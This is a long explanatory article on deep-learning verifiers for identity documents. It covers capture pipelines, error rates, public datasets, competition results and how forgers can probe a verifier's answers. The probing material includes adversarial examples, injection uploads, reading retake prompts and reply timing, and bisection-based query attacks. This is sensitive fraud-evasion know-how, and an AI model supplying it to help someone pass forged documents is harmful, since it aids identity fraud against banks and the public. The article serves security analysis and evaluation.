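# Deep Learning for Document Authentication and the Risk of a Verifier That Forgers Can Probe

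## What a learned document verifier does and what a forger needs from it

Document authentication means determining whether a passport, cheque, invoice or certificate came from its apparent issuer and whether anyone has altered it since. Forensic document examiners do this for courts by comparing the physical document's ink, print and paper with known specimens. Banks, government agencies and age-check services have to check documents from large numbers of people they never meet, often with only a photograph of each document. Many use a learned verifier, a model (usually a neural network) trained on images of genuine and forged documents that returns a score or a verdict for each new image.

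Anyone, including a forger, can submit an image to such a service. A forger whose document fails can change it, submit it again and compare the results. Probing means submitting inputs to a verifier to learn from its answers how to get a forgery accepted. A query is one submission and the verifier's answer to it.

### From camera to verdict

When a person opens a bank account from home with a driving licence, the service usually checks their identity in three steps, according to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for online identity services. The service collects the evidence, confirms that it is authentic and accurate, and then confirms that the issuer gave it to the applicant. The learned verifier is used in the second step.

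The applicant first photographs the licence with a phone. Software checks the picture for blur, glare and missing corners, and requests another if the quality is too low. *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards* (2026) justifies this check on the grounds that poor images cause services to reject legitimate documents and misclassify attacks. NIST requires live capture, in which the applicant takes the picture during the session and the software looks for signs of a physical document. But in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) examined age-verification providers for adult websites in four European countries and found that five of the eight that checked documents let users upload an existing file.

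Next, software finds the card's edges, then straightens and resizes the card. One proposed design, *Agentic AI Microservice Framework for Deepfake and Document Fraud Detection* (2026), also removes compression artefacts at this stage. However, resizing and recompression can alter the traces that would expose a manipulation, according to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of identity-document forgery and its detection.

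A text reader then extracts the name, dates and document number, and the service compares the layout with a stored template. Many documents also have a machine-readable zone, a few lines of standardised characters that repeat the printed data, and NIST requires automated systems to compare the two. This comparison catches careless forgers, but some counterfeits have correct check digits. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), the certification rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, sorts forgeries into four levels of sophistication and includes such counterfeits from the second level up.

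The authenticity model gives the image a score *s*, say between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the image is more like the genuine documents in the training data. The verifier accepts the image if *s* is at least *t*, a threshold the operator has chosen, and otherwise rejects it. Separate components compare the portrait with a selfie and look up the applicant's details in outside records.

Some cases go on to a human reviewer. NIST recommends manual review as a supplement to automated decisions, but its guidelines also recognise "remote unattended" proofing, in which no employee takes part. The FIDO Alliance certifies only the automated part of a product, because a test that included human checks would have to be developed separately. Its certification therefore does not measure how much a vendor's reviewers add.

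### What a photograph keeps

An examiner who holds the card can inspect physical evidence that a phone photograph only partly captures. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, lists the materials (security paper, polycarbonate) and the printing methods (offset, inkjet, dye-sublimation, laser engraving), each of which leaves its own texture. Iridescent ink has a granular glitter under ordinary light. NIST requires services that use human inspectors to train them in such features and give them tools such as magnifiers and ultraviolet lamps.

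| Feature | With the card in hand | In one ordinary phone photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Inks that react to ultraviolet light | Visible under a lamp | Absent |
| Raised letters and tactile engraving | Touch and slanting light reveal them | Some shading at most |
| Holograms and colour-changing ink | Change as the examiner tilts the card | One fixed angle, sometimes hidden by glare |
| Microprinting | Readable under a magnifier | Usually a blurred line |
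| Fine background line patterns | Visible | Partly visible if the image is sharp |
| Layout, fonts, portrait, printed data | Visible | Mostly intact |

Microprinting fares so badly because its letters are so small. The FIDO Alliance requires its laboratories to use test images of at least 300 dots per inch. At that resolution, a standard card 85.6 mm wide spans about 1,010 pixels, and a letter 0.2 mm tall is between two and three pixels high, which is too few to read. If the software then shrinks the card to 500 pixels across, the letter is little more than one pixel high.

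The FIDO Alliance warns that a verification product may not check every security feature on a document, because a user's device may be unable to capture some features in visible light. Blur and compression remove further detail. Vinogradov counts low-quality captures among the major weaknesses of remote checks, since they hide the differences between genuine and false documents from both people and software. The FIDO test levels include forgeries that the attacker has deliberately blurred. A short video of the applicant tilting the card captures some of the way a hologram changes with angle. Reading a passport's chip is a different kind of check, which relies on the issuer's digital signature and needs no judgement about an image.

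The photograph also contains evidence of how it was made. A picture of a screen often shows moiré, a wavy interference pattern between the screen's pixel grid and the camera's, and a picture of a printout may show the printer's dots. Learned verifiers can detect these traces, and for many verifiers this is a large part of the task.

### Two error rates and one threshold

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of forgeries it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of genuine documents it rejects. Tests under the ISO standard use the terms APCER and BPCER for these rates, while NIST and the FIDO Alliance use DFAR and DFRR. NIST allows at most 10% for each.

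Raising the threshold *t* rejects more forgeries but also more genuine documents. Researchers often summarize a verifier by its equal error rate, the value at which the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, although few operators would choose to run a service there. The tradeoff can be steep. In June 2026, Das and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, on printed forgeries and genuine cards. At the default threshold, it accepted 37% of the forged images and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. With the threshold strict enough to limit false acceptances to 1%, it rejected 78% of the genuine ones. The test had only 136 genuine images, so the figures are rough, but all nine models in the comparison rejected more than 70% of them at the same false acceptance rate.

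To interpret error rates, readers also need the base rate, the share of submissions that are forgeries. Suppose a service receives 100,000 submissions, of which 1% are forgeries, and its verifier has a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 3%. The second column of figures applies NIST's ceilings to the same submissions.

| Outcome | 5% false acceptance, 3% false rejection | 10% for both |
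|---|---|---|
| Forgeries accepted (of 1,000) | 50 | 100 |
| Forgeries rejected | 950 | 900 |
| Genuine documents rejected (of 99,000) | 2,970 | 9,900 |
| Share of all rejections that are genuine | 76% | 92% |

Three out of four people the better verifier rejects are honest, so an operator can hardly treat a rejection as proof of fraud, and will want to offer a second photograph, a helpful message or a human reviewer. These are reasonable ways to treat customers, but they also give a forger more attempts and more information.

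The meaning of a published error rate depends on how many attempts it covers. The FIDO Alliance allows a product up to five attempts in one transaction and measures errors per transaction. If a forgery had a 5% chance of passing each attempt, and the attempts were independent, its chance of passing at least once in five would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Attempts with the same card are far from independent, so the true figure could be much lower. A forger who changes the card between attempts, based on what happened, could do better.

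### The acceptance region

Sets make the forger's position easier to state. Let *X* be the set of all images that the verifier can take as input. Within it, *G* holds the images of genuine documents, and *A*, the acceptance region, holds every image whose score reaches the threshold:

*A* = { *x* in *X* : *s*(*x*) ≥ *t* }

An ideal verifier would have *A* = *G*. Nobody can define *G* in terms of pixels, so developers collect a sample of genuine and forged images and train the network until most of the genuine ones score above *t* and most of the forged ones score below it. If the sample is representative, the network will also score most other images from the same sources correctly. It still returns a score for images outside the range of those sources, because it computes a number for any input, but no training data constrained that score.

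The region outside is vast. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values with 256 possible levels each, so *X* has 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ members, a number with more than seven million digits. Nearly all of these images look like static, but those that show a legible name and a face in the layout of a driving licence are still far too many for any training set to cover.

Let *C* be the set of images that carry the false content a particular forger wants, such as one person's face beside another person's name, in a form the text reader can read. No genuine document carries this content, so *C* and *G* share no members. The forger needs only one image in *A* ∩ *C*, while the operator needs *A* ∩ *C* to be empty for every false content a forger might choose. The forger's image need not be close to *G*. Lacking the right ink, engraving or hologram matters only to the extent that it lowers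 the score.

A measured false acceptance rate is the fraction of one particular collection of forgeries that the verifier accepts. It is a limited guide to how often a forger who learns from rejections will succeed, because that forger's later attempts are no longer drawn from the same collection. If 5% of a test set passes and the forger discovers what the accepted images have in common, further forgeries of that sort may pass nearly every time.

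The argument shows only that training does not rule out a useful image in *A*. It does not show whether one exists for a given verifier or how long a search would take. There is seldom doubt that one exists, because every false acceptance in a test is an example. When the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven document-validation products in 2025, one met the target for false acceptances and a different one met the target for false rejections, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The length of the search is harder to determine and depends on how much each of the verifier's answers reveals.

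Other stages of the pipeline reduce the set of images that a forger can use. If every case goes to human review, and *H* is the set of images the reviewers would pass, the forger needs an image in *A* ∩ *C* ∩ *H*. A face comparison or a lookup in the issuer's records adds another condition. A stolen licence, however, needs no forgery. Its image belongs to *G*, so the verifier is right to accept it, and only the later stages can catch the thief.

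### Why people and models fail on different forgeries

How much a reviewer helps depends on how far *H* and *A* differ. They probably differ considerably, because people and networks use different evidence. A network may respond to noise patterns or printer dots that no person would notice, and it may ignore something that any person would find absurd.

Lavermicocca and colleagues submitted deliberately recognisable fakes to the eight age-verification providers that accepted documents, and four of them let through images that a clerk would have stopped. The experiment tested whether the providers checked for fraud at all or only read the date of birth. Some of the four may have had no authenticity model, so the result does not show that four neural networks were fooled. The effect for a forger is the same either way, because the accepted images lay in *A* and far outside *H*.

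The opposite case, a forgery that gets past people, occurs in lending. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) found no support for using visual plausibility to detect AI-edited financial documents. It recommends comparing names, account digits and taxpayer numbers across an applicant's papers, but warns that agreement among them cannot prove that they came from the issuer. Appearance may help so little because, as Vinogradov explains, everyone has long practice with faces but hardly anyone examines documents closely enough to know how an engraved portrait should look. With that knowledge, Vinogradov could tell the output of late-2025 image generators from real documents by its over-smooth textures and damaged fine print. This was one expert's qualitative inspection, and image generators have improved since. Still, it suggests that the reviewer in a pipeline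 contributes most when trained and when the image is sharp enough to apply that training.

### Adversarial examples and the routes into the system

An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to make a model misjudge it. Around 2004, spammers got messages past learned filters by adding words typical of legitimate email. From 2014, researchers showed that small changes to pixels could make deep neural networks mislabel photographs.

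A simplified score shows how small changes can have a large effect. Suppose the score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, *s*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*. Moving every value by a small amount *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by *ε* Σ |*wᵢ*|. With three million values, this adds up to a large increase even though no single pixel changes visibly. A deep network behaves approximately like a weighted sum for small enough changes. The forger starts from an image in *C* that the verifier rejects and looks for a nearby one in both *C* and *A*. The change only has to be small enough that the false content stays legible, or that a reviewer notices nothing odd.

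The altered image must still reach the model. In a presentation attack, the forger holds a false document, a printout or a screen in front of the camera. Photographing a printed or displayed image leaves traces such as moiré, and the camera's angle, lighting and noise may also erase a delicate alteration. In an injection attack, the forger sends a false image into the system digitally instead of presenting a physical document to a camera. Das and colleagues count uploads through an ordinary web form as injection, along with compromised camera streams. The forger then controls every pixel that arrives, and detectors that look for signs of printing or of a screen may find none. NIST considers every type of remote proofing vulnerable to injection in some way and requires services to check for virtual cameras and device emulators. It regards live capture as a way to make such attacks harder,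 but not to prevent them completely.

Attackers can also attack the systems around the model by tampering with a stored score or a log. These attacks require no knowledge of what the verifier accepts. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* leaves attacks on infrastructure to conventional computer security.

### Levels of access

The difficulty of finding a point in *A* ∩ *C* depends on what the forger can see of the verifier. Researchers distinguish three levels.

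With white-box access, the forger has the model and can calculate how each pixel affects the score without submitting anything. Such access is plausible because research groups publish models. One of the detectors compared by Das and colleagues was a competition entry with openly released weights. A company that builds its product on a public model gives forgers part of this advantage.

A forger with score access submits images and receives a numerical score for each. Two versions of a forgery can both fail but score differently, for example 0.31 and 0.38, so the forger can see which change helped.

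A forger with decision access learns only whether the verifier accepted a document. The verifier rejects near misses and hopeless forgeries alike, so the forger learns little from a single rejection about what to change. The forger may train a surrogate model, which imitates the verifier, and develop an attack on it in private. Using that attack on the real verifier is called a transfer attack.

### What counts as an answer

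Laboratory studies usually assume that a forger has one of these levels of access, but an applicant to a bank does not fit any of them exactly. The bank combines the document score with the face comparison, the record lookups and perhaps a reviewer's opinion, so a refusal may have nothing to do with the document. In that respect the forger has less than decision access. But the service also reveals information besides its decision.

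A request to retake the photo is the most common example. In a pipeline that checks quality first, the request means that the image never reached the authenticity model. If the next photo does not trigger the request, it has passed the quality check. *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards* argues that quality measures should be explainable, so that users can understand a poor score and improve the picture. This helps honest applicants, but a forger can read the same explanation. Error messages can be more specific. For example, a notice that the date of birth does not match the machine-readable zone reveals which check failed and which field was involved.

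A forger can also learn from how long a reply takes. The FIDO Alliance expects automated processing of a physical document to take less than a minute. A reply within seconds therefore suggests that software decided alone, while a reply the next morning suggests that a person reviewed the case, perhaps because the score fell near the threshold. Queues and outages also cause delays, so neither inference is reliable, but a forger with many attempts can average out this noise. The threats NIST lists include automated enrolment, in which attackers use scripts to submit large numbers of applications.

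Account approval gives a forger the clearest feedback, because it means that one image, with its false content, got through the whole process. After a refusal, the forger has to guess which stage rejected the application. NIST requires services to notify applicants of successful proofing at a validated address, with the name of the service and the date.

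## How well learned verifiers catch fixed sets of forgeries

Researchers usually test a learned verifier on a fixed set of images. They collect genuine documents, make forgeries and run every image through the verifier once, and nobody revises a forgery after seeing its score. Results vary widely between sets. One design had an equal error rate of 0% on a public dataset it had not been trained on, while the winner of an international contest later did no better than chance on forgeries made by someone else. Performance depends largely on which trace the verifier relies on and whether the forgery leaves that trace.

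### The main designs and their traces

The simplest design is a whole-image classifier. Developers take a network pretrained on everyday photographs, shrink each card image to a standard size such as 384 by 384 pixels, and train the network to sort cards into classes: genuine, printed, displayed on a screen, or composite (a card with a face or text from another card). The network learns which cues to use during training. Das and colleagues describe a version that uses one network to detect composites and another to separate real cards from prints and screens. A later system from the same line of research was trained on 190,000 images. Such classifiers do well on cards like those in their training data and much worse on new countries, cameras and kinds of forgery. They also return a single score for the whole image, so a reviewer cannot tell which part of the card lowered it.

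Frequency analysis can reveal repeating patterns in an image. A Fourier transform rewrites the image as a sum of waves, and a regular pattern appears as a sharp peak at its frequency. A screen pattern that repeats 0.9 times per camera pixel gives the same samples as one that repeats 0.1 times per pixel, so the photo shows a moiré band every ten pixels. Printer dots also produce peaks. Some networks learn from these peaks directly, and others combine them with the colour distortions that printing and photographing cause. Dense modern displays leave a fainter pattern, and a file that nobody has printed or displayed has none.

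Camera-noise methods look for a mismatch inside the image. A phone's sensor and software leave faint noise across the whole photograph, and text or a face from another source interrupts it. TruFor, a general-purpose forgery detector from 2023, extracts this noise with a network called Noiseprint++ (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, *FantasyID*, 2025). It combines the noise with the visible image and returns a map of suspicious regions, a map of its confidence in them and an overall score. MMFusion extends TruFor with two more noise filters. *EdgeDoc* (2025) presents a smaller network for ID cards that takes the image and the noise map as input. All three suit files edited after capture. If the forger prints the edited card and photographs it, one camera takes the entire picture, so most of the mismatch should vanish and the verifier has to find traces of printing instead.

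Other designs start from DINOv2, a vision model that learned general features from unlabelled images. Muñoz-Haro and colleagues trained it on small, anonymised patches of real Spanish identity cards. According to Das and colleagues, this is the design that reached 0% on an unseen dataset, DLC-2021. Patches keep fine texture that would be lost if the whole card were shrunk, and they let researchers publish data from real documents without exposing anyone's identity. But a patch is too small to show whether the name in one part of the card matches the machine-readable zone in another. The published patches came from only 30 people's documents, and the forgeries among them were all printed copies or cards shown on screens.

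Vision-language models take an image and a written question, so an operator can ask whether a card looks genuine. These models can detect a mismatched font or an expiry date earlier than the issue date. Das and colleagues cite a comparison on edited text in which OpenAI's GPT-4o did far better than open models, including two built for forgery detection. Image resolution mattered a great deal because the edited fields were small.

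How much training such models need is less clear. In another study the survey covers, a small vision-language model trained on real Chilean and Mexican cards had equal error rates of 0.93% on the Chilean cards and 5.99% on the Mexican ones. Models without task-specific training had error rates above 45%.

The value of a font check also depends on the script. When Das and colleagues had generative models fill in text fields 200 times, the models drew the characters correctly in 98% of the English fields, 12% of the Chinese and 6% of the Bengali. Misshapen characters are therefore a useful sign of forgery on a Bengali card, as long as image generators keep producing them.

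### What the public datasets contain

Privacy law keeps most images of real identity documents out of public datasets, so researchers use mock-ups. Das and colleagues examined nine datasets or families of datasets, and only one came from real identity documents. The table shows seven of the nine.

| Dataset | Size | What counts as genuine | Forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDV family (2019–2023) | About 76,000 images and clips | Laminated paper mock-ups | Prints and false holograms, in one part only |
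| DLC-2021 | 1,424 clips | Laminated MIDV mock-ups | Prints and screens |
| KID34K (2023) | 34,662 images | Plastic cards with invented identities | Prints and screens |
| SIDTD (2024) | About 75,000 images and clips | MIDV templates | Copied or repainted fields, some photographed again |
| IDNet (2024) | 837,060 images | AI-generated templates | Composites, blended faces, rewritten text |
| FantasyID (2025) | 1,086 genuine images | Printed plastic cards of invented design | Face swaps and AI text edits |
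| FakeIDet-db (2025) | 48,400 patches | Patches of real Spanish cards | Prints and screens |

MIDV-500, the first dataset in its family, began with 50 specimen documents from Wikimedia Commons. Its makers digitally removed the word "specimen", then printed the cards and filmed them. That was reasonable for the dataset's original purpose of training software to read documents. Korshunov and colleagues point out that it is awkward for forgery detection, because the "genuine" images were themselves edited. DLC-2021 and SIDTD have the same flaw because they build on the same documents.

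FantasyID imitates no official document. Its makers drew 13 templates in ten languages, filled them with invented personal data and openly licensed photographs of real people, and printed 362 plastic cards. They captured each card with two phones and an office scanner, then swapped faces and rewrote text in the images. The genuine cards are therefore free of digital tampering, but they lack the holograms and special inks of a government card.

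No dataset in the survey combined physical forgeries, digital composites and fully AI-generated documents. Microblink's *FREUID Challenge*, a 2026 contest, partly fills this gap by including both AI edits and physical alterations to printed cards. It also covers document types that were poorly represented in earlier datasets.

### Three contests on identity cards

The International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) has hosted three contests that test competing verifiers on images hidden from the teams. *First Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Damer and colleagues, 2024) describes the first. Five teams submitted eight models, trained on whatever data they could get. The test set had 5,000 genuine images and 16,000 composites, prints and screens, with cards from Chile, Guatemala, Panama and Mexico. The best model, from an anonymous team, had an equal error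 rate of 21.87%. Two other models returned the same score for every image.

Performance depended heavily on which country's cards were tested. One model from IDVC, a company in Santiago, had an equal error rate of 3.00% on Chilean cards and 30.28% on Mexican ones. The organisers attribute the better Chilean result to the international standard those cards follow, which fixes the position of the photograph and the size of the letters. Familiarity with Chilean cards probably helped too, since IDVC described its training images for the following year's contest as mostly Chilean.

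The organisers also entered their own model, outside the ranking, which had an equal error rate of 4.58%. It was trained on 267,664 private images, including almost 65,000 of genuine cards. The comparison is somewhat biased in its favour, because the organisers had made its training forgeries by the same methods as the test forgeries, and both sets included Chilean cards. Its error rate was 0.70% on Chilean cards, against 2.50% to 7.20% on cards from the three countries absent from its training data. Even on the country where it did worst, its error rate was lower than any competitor's.

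*Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers split the 2025 contest into tracks to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data. Track 1 teams used a shared set of 12,000 mock-up images, while Track 2 teams could add any data they had. The organisers say they kept the 2024 test set, although the reports on the two contests give different totals for it (21,000 and 23,851 images).

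| Model | Training images | Equal error rate | Genuine cards rejected at 1% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 winner (anonymous) | Public datasets and internal images | 21.87% | 90.70% |
| 2025 Track 1 winner (Dragons) | 12,000 shared mock-up images | 11.34% | 61.04% |
| 2025 Track 2 winner (Incode) | About 218,000, mostly of real documents | 6.36% | 23.04% |
| Organisers' private-data model, 2025 run | 267,664 private images | 6.07% | 23.64% |

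The 11.34% that reviews often quote is thus the 2025 result for training on mock-ups, and a company with real documents nearly halved it. Private data did not guarantee a low error rate, however. IDVC entered Track 2 with about 140,000 private images, again mostly Chilean, and had an equal error rate of 23.87%.

The contests rank models by a weighted average of their false rejection rates, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 at false acceptance rates of 10%, 5% and 1%. In the newest results, from July 2026, Incode won both tracks, with averages of 27.82% on Track 1 and 68.71% on the harder Track 2, according to *The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2026). Because the false rejection rate can only rise as the threshold tightens, Incode's verifier must have rejected at least 68.71% of genuine documents on Track 2 at a false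 acceptance rate of 1%. Incode's average in 2025 was 14.76%, but the increase doesn't show that its verifier got worse, because the 2026 contest added passports and drew its attacks from more varied sources.

### Why mock-ups inflate scores

A classifier learns whatever separates genuine from forged images in its training data. In real documents, that difference is related to how a government makes a card and how a forger imitates it. When researchers make both kinds as mock-ups, the difference may instead come from their own procedure. All the "genuine" cards might come from one printer, or all the forged files might have passed through one editing program. A network that learns such an artifact scores very well on test images from the same dataset.

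Repeated images of the same cards make the problem worse. KID34K has 34,662 images of only 82 cards, more than 400 per card. Unless researchers put all images of a card in either the training set or the test set, a network can partly memorise the cards.

Training on mock-ups can also lead a network to accept forgeries. The "genuine" images in the 2025 training set show designs that the organisers had printed on PVC, the plastic of ordinary bank cards, but the test set counts a PVC print as a forgery. A network that fits the training data well would tend to accept the texture of a card printer's output, which is what a forger with a card printer would produce. In 2024, Tapia and colleagues had already blamed the use of PVC prints in place of genuine cards for confusing classifiers about prints and screens. The rules for Track 2 of the latest contest, IJCB PAD ID-Card 2026, define a genuine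 card as a real one from a volunteer and count any PVC copy as a print attack.

In the 2024 contest, a model built on MIDV-500 had an equal error rate of 50.63% on the real cards. The organisers also retrained their private-data model with 55,514 added forgeries from public datasets, and its equal error rate rose from 4.58% to 9.02%. On the Mexican cards, however, the rate fell from 5.80% to 4.10%, so adding public images is not always harmful.

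### Face swaps and finely blended text

The IJCB contests of 2024 and 2025 left out injection attacks. FantasyID tested four off-the-shelf detectors on forged files, and on face swaps three of the four did about as well as guessing or worse. The average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates, which is 50% for guessing, was 37.8% for MMFusion, 48.3% for TruFor, and 50.0% and 58.2% for two detectors meant for fully synthetic images. The face-swapping program blurs the edge of the new face into its surroundings, whereas TruFor works best on regions with a hard, pasted edge.

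Edited text had such edges, and given one genuine and one forged image, TruFor scored the genuine one higher more than 99% of the time. It still rejected 62% of the genuine cards, because the researchers had chosen a threshold that accepted 10% of forgeries on one group of cards, and that threshold was far too strict for new card designs. A bank that adds a new document type could have the same problem, even if its model separates genuine documents from forgeries well.

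The DeepID challenge at the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) used FantasyID for training. Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* that 26 teams submitted working systems and that only six beat TruFor at telling genuine images from forged ones. The organisers tested each system on further FantasyID cards and on 20,000 images from PXL Vision, an identity-verification company. The teams never saw the PXL Vision images, which showed real documents and forgeries made from them. The organisers scored each system by F1, which combines false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 1.

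The Sunlight team from Sun Yat-sen University won with 0.991 on FantasyID, but its score fell to 0.719 on the real documents. UAM-Biometrics, from Madrid, scored only 0.712 on FantasyID but had the best score on real documents, 0.788. The team had adapted TruFor with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which may have kept the new model from learning FantasyID's peculiarities.

The Sunlight team noticed one such peculiarity in the training data, where the genuine images had a JPEG quality setting of 95 and the forged ones 75. A network could separate them by compression alone. Sunlight recompressed its training images at random quality settings, which should have weakened this shortcut. Nobody has shown how much any team's score depended on it.

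Simple logical checks improved detection only slightly. One team read the dates on each card and rejected impossible ones, such as an expiry date before the date of issue. Together with two further checks on edges and fonts, this raised TruFor's overall score from 0.706 to 0.709. Either the forgeries seldom contained such errors or the software could not read them.

The hardest forgeries changed only one field on a real document, either the first name, last name, birth date or expiry date. The organisers trained a text generator on the private documents to match their style, then applied Poisson blending, which adjusts the colours of an inserted patch to merge smoothly with the background. No system detected these forgeries better than chance, and the correlation between the regions the systems marked as altered and the true ones was close to zero. An under-age customer needs to change only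 the birth date, which may cover less than one per cent of the card.

### Nine models on new forgeries

Das and colleagues tested several of these designs on the same images, in the study that also produced the GPT-5 figures in the previous section. They reconstructed card layouts from a public European register and from Indian formats, filled in faces and text with generative editing, and printed 140 forged cards on PVC. They photographed each card with four devices, which gave 560 images. Another 136 images showed genuine documents under similar conditions, and some of these documents had the same layouts as the forgeries.

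None of the nine models had seen these cards. The four from OpenAI and Google were not trained for the task and received a fixed prompt for a verdict and a confidence score. "Default" in the table means a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Document training | Forgeries accepted, default | Genuine rejected, default | Equal error rate | Genuine rejected at 1% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 37.14% | 5.88% | 13.77% | 78.24% |
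| GPT-5 Mini | None | 37.14% | 0.00% | 14.71% | 93.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 24.29% | 17.65% | 17.65% | 73.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30.71% | 2.94% | 28.48% | 100.00% |
| DINOv2 | DLC-2021, KID34K | 27.14% | 38.24% | 29.41% | 97.06% |
| Chen and colleagues' recapture detector | DLC-2021, KID34K | 27.86% | 32.35% | 32.32% | 79.41% |
| EdgeDoc | FantasyID | 30.71% | 76.47% | 47.06% | 97.79% |
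| Sunlight | FantasyID | 25.00% | 61.76% | 50.71% | 94.12% |
| Li and colleagues' two-branch detector | DLC-2021, KID34K | 32.14% | 82.35% | 52.14% | 100.00% |

The general-purpose models had the four lowest equal error rates. The test was somewhat unfair to two of the specialists, EdgeDoc and Sunlight, because they were trained to find edits in digital files and these forgeries were printed cards. The other three specialists were trained on prints and screens, but from mock-up datasets, and they did poorly on real cards and new layouts.

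At the default threshold, GPT-5 Mini rejected no genuine cards but accepted 37% of the forgeries. Its stated confidence in genuine cards barely varied, with a mean of 0.833 and a standard deviation of 0.034, so a stricter threshold soon rejected genuine cards as well.

These figures are rough because one per cent of 560 images is fewer than six, so two convincing cards, each photographed four times, could determine the threshold in the last column. Some entries also look odd. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini have identical results on the forgeries, including the mean and spread of their scores, which may be a copying error. Das and colleagues state that the default threshold for Gemini 2.5 Flash is the equal-error point, yet the two error rates at that threshold differ by almost seven points. No model came close to being usable alone at a strict setting, so the overall finding does not depend on any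 single entry.

The researchers queried the OpenAI and Google models on 1 June 2026. OpenAI has since replaced its models with the GPT-6 series, and Google has replaced its with Gemini 4. These newer models may well do better on the same 140 cards, but image generators have also improved since then, so a forger today could make better cards.

### Forgeries made without feedback

Nobody who made these forgeries used a verifier's outputs to improve them. The IJCB organisers prepared their prints and composites in advance, and Das and colleagues printed their 140 cards before any model had classified one.

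The finely blended text in the DeepID challenge came closest to the work of an adaptive forger. Its makers knew that many detectors look for pasted edges, so they removed those edges. This general knowledge was enough to reduce every system to chance performance without any queries. Researchers who attack a particular model use far more information.

In the 2025 IJCB contest, nine participants submitted 25 models to Track 1 and seven submitted 49 to Track 2. An automatic platform scored each submission on the hidden test set and posted every participant's best result, so a team could use this feedback to revise its verifier and try again. A forger who probes a deployed service instead revises the forgery, and the verifier stays the same until its operator updates it. Incode's equal error rate of 6.36% does not measure how many queries that forger would need.

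## How much a verifier's answers reveal in theory

The simplest way to get a forgery past a verifier is to keep trying. If each try passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 5%, this comes to 40% for ten tries and 90% for 45.

Repeated tries with the same card are far from independent, because an unchanged file normally gets the same score every time and new photographs share the card's flaws. Suppose that 10% of forged cards pass half the time and the other 90% never pass. The average pass rate is still 5%, but ten tries with one card succeed only about 10% of the time. The formula overstates how much repeated tries help whenever each card has its own fixed probability of passing.

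It can also understate the danger, since it describes a forger who learns nothing from a rejection. Information theory gives a rough measure, in bits, of how much the forger can learn from each verdict. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If a verifier rejects 95% of submissions, the forger can usually predict the verdict, so it carries 0.29 bits on average. A forger who chooses submissions that are equally likely to pass or fail gets a full bit from each.

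### Bisection and a toy verifier

Suppose a forger has one image that the verifier rejects and one that it accepts, such as a photograph of the forger's own licence. Mixing the two in different proportions gives a line of images between them, and somewhere along it the verdict changes. To find such a point by bisection, the forger submits the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends received different verdicts, and repeats. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original length. Most of these mixtures would be useless as documents, but the verdicts on them show where the line crosses the boundary of the acceptance region.

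For example, a toy verifier measures two properties of an image, *a* and *b*, and accepts the image when 2*a* + *b* is at least 10. The forger does not know this rule and has an image at (3, 2), which the verifier rejects because 2*a* + *b* is only 8. The forger raises *a* alone, bisects, and finds that the verdict changes at *a* = 4, one unit away. Raising *b* alone takes two units to change the verdict. The forger can therefore infer that *a* has twice the weight of *b* without having seen a score.

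The forger's best change depends on the penalty for changing each property. If a unit change in either property carries the same penalty and the penalties add up, raising *a* by 1 is best. If a unit of *a* carries three times the penalty, perhaps because it makes the false name harder to read, raising *b* by 2 is better. If the forger wants to minimize straight-line distance, the nearest accepted point is (3.8, 2.4), which is 0.89 units away and changes both properties.

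With score access, the same forger would need only three queries. The sums at (3, 2), (4, 2) and (3, 3) are 8, 10 and 9, which give both weights directly. Hiding the score means the forger needs perhaps ten queries for each measurement instead of one, which is a real obstacle if a service allows five attempts but a small one if it allows thousands.

### Query bounds for linear and convex classifiers

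In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) extended this reasoning to any number of features. Their main example was a spam filter that adds up a message's weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, which makes it a linear classifier. The attacker starts with one accepted and one rejected message and can submit any combination of feature values.

The attack first turns the rejected message into the accepted one, one feature at a time. The verdict must change at some point, and the feature that changes it has a nonzero weight. This takes at most *n* queries for *n* features. The attacker then moves to a point just beside the boundary and searches along every other feature in turn, as in the toy example, to find its relative weight. Finally, the attacker changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, because the same gain from any other feature would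 have a higher cost.

Lowd and Meek proved that, for any positive *ε*, this method finds an accepted message whose cost is at most 1 + *ε* times the minimum. The number of queries grows polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the number of digits needed to write down the weights and the starting messages.

An attacker cannot use bisection on features that are simply present or absent. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether such a feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. But if every change counts equally, an attacker can still use polynomially many queries to find an accepted message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, with only partial knowledge of the classifier.

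Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, went further by not trying to learn the boundary. They studied classifiers whose accepted or rejected set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. These include linear classifiers and detectors that reject everything outside a sphere of normal examples.

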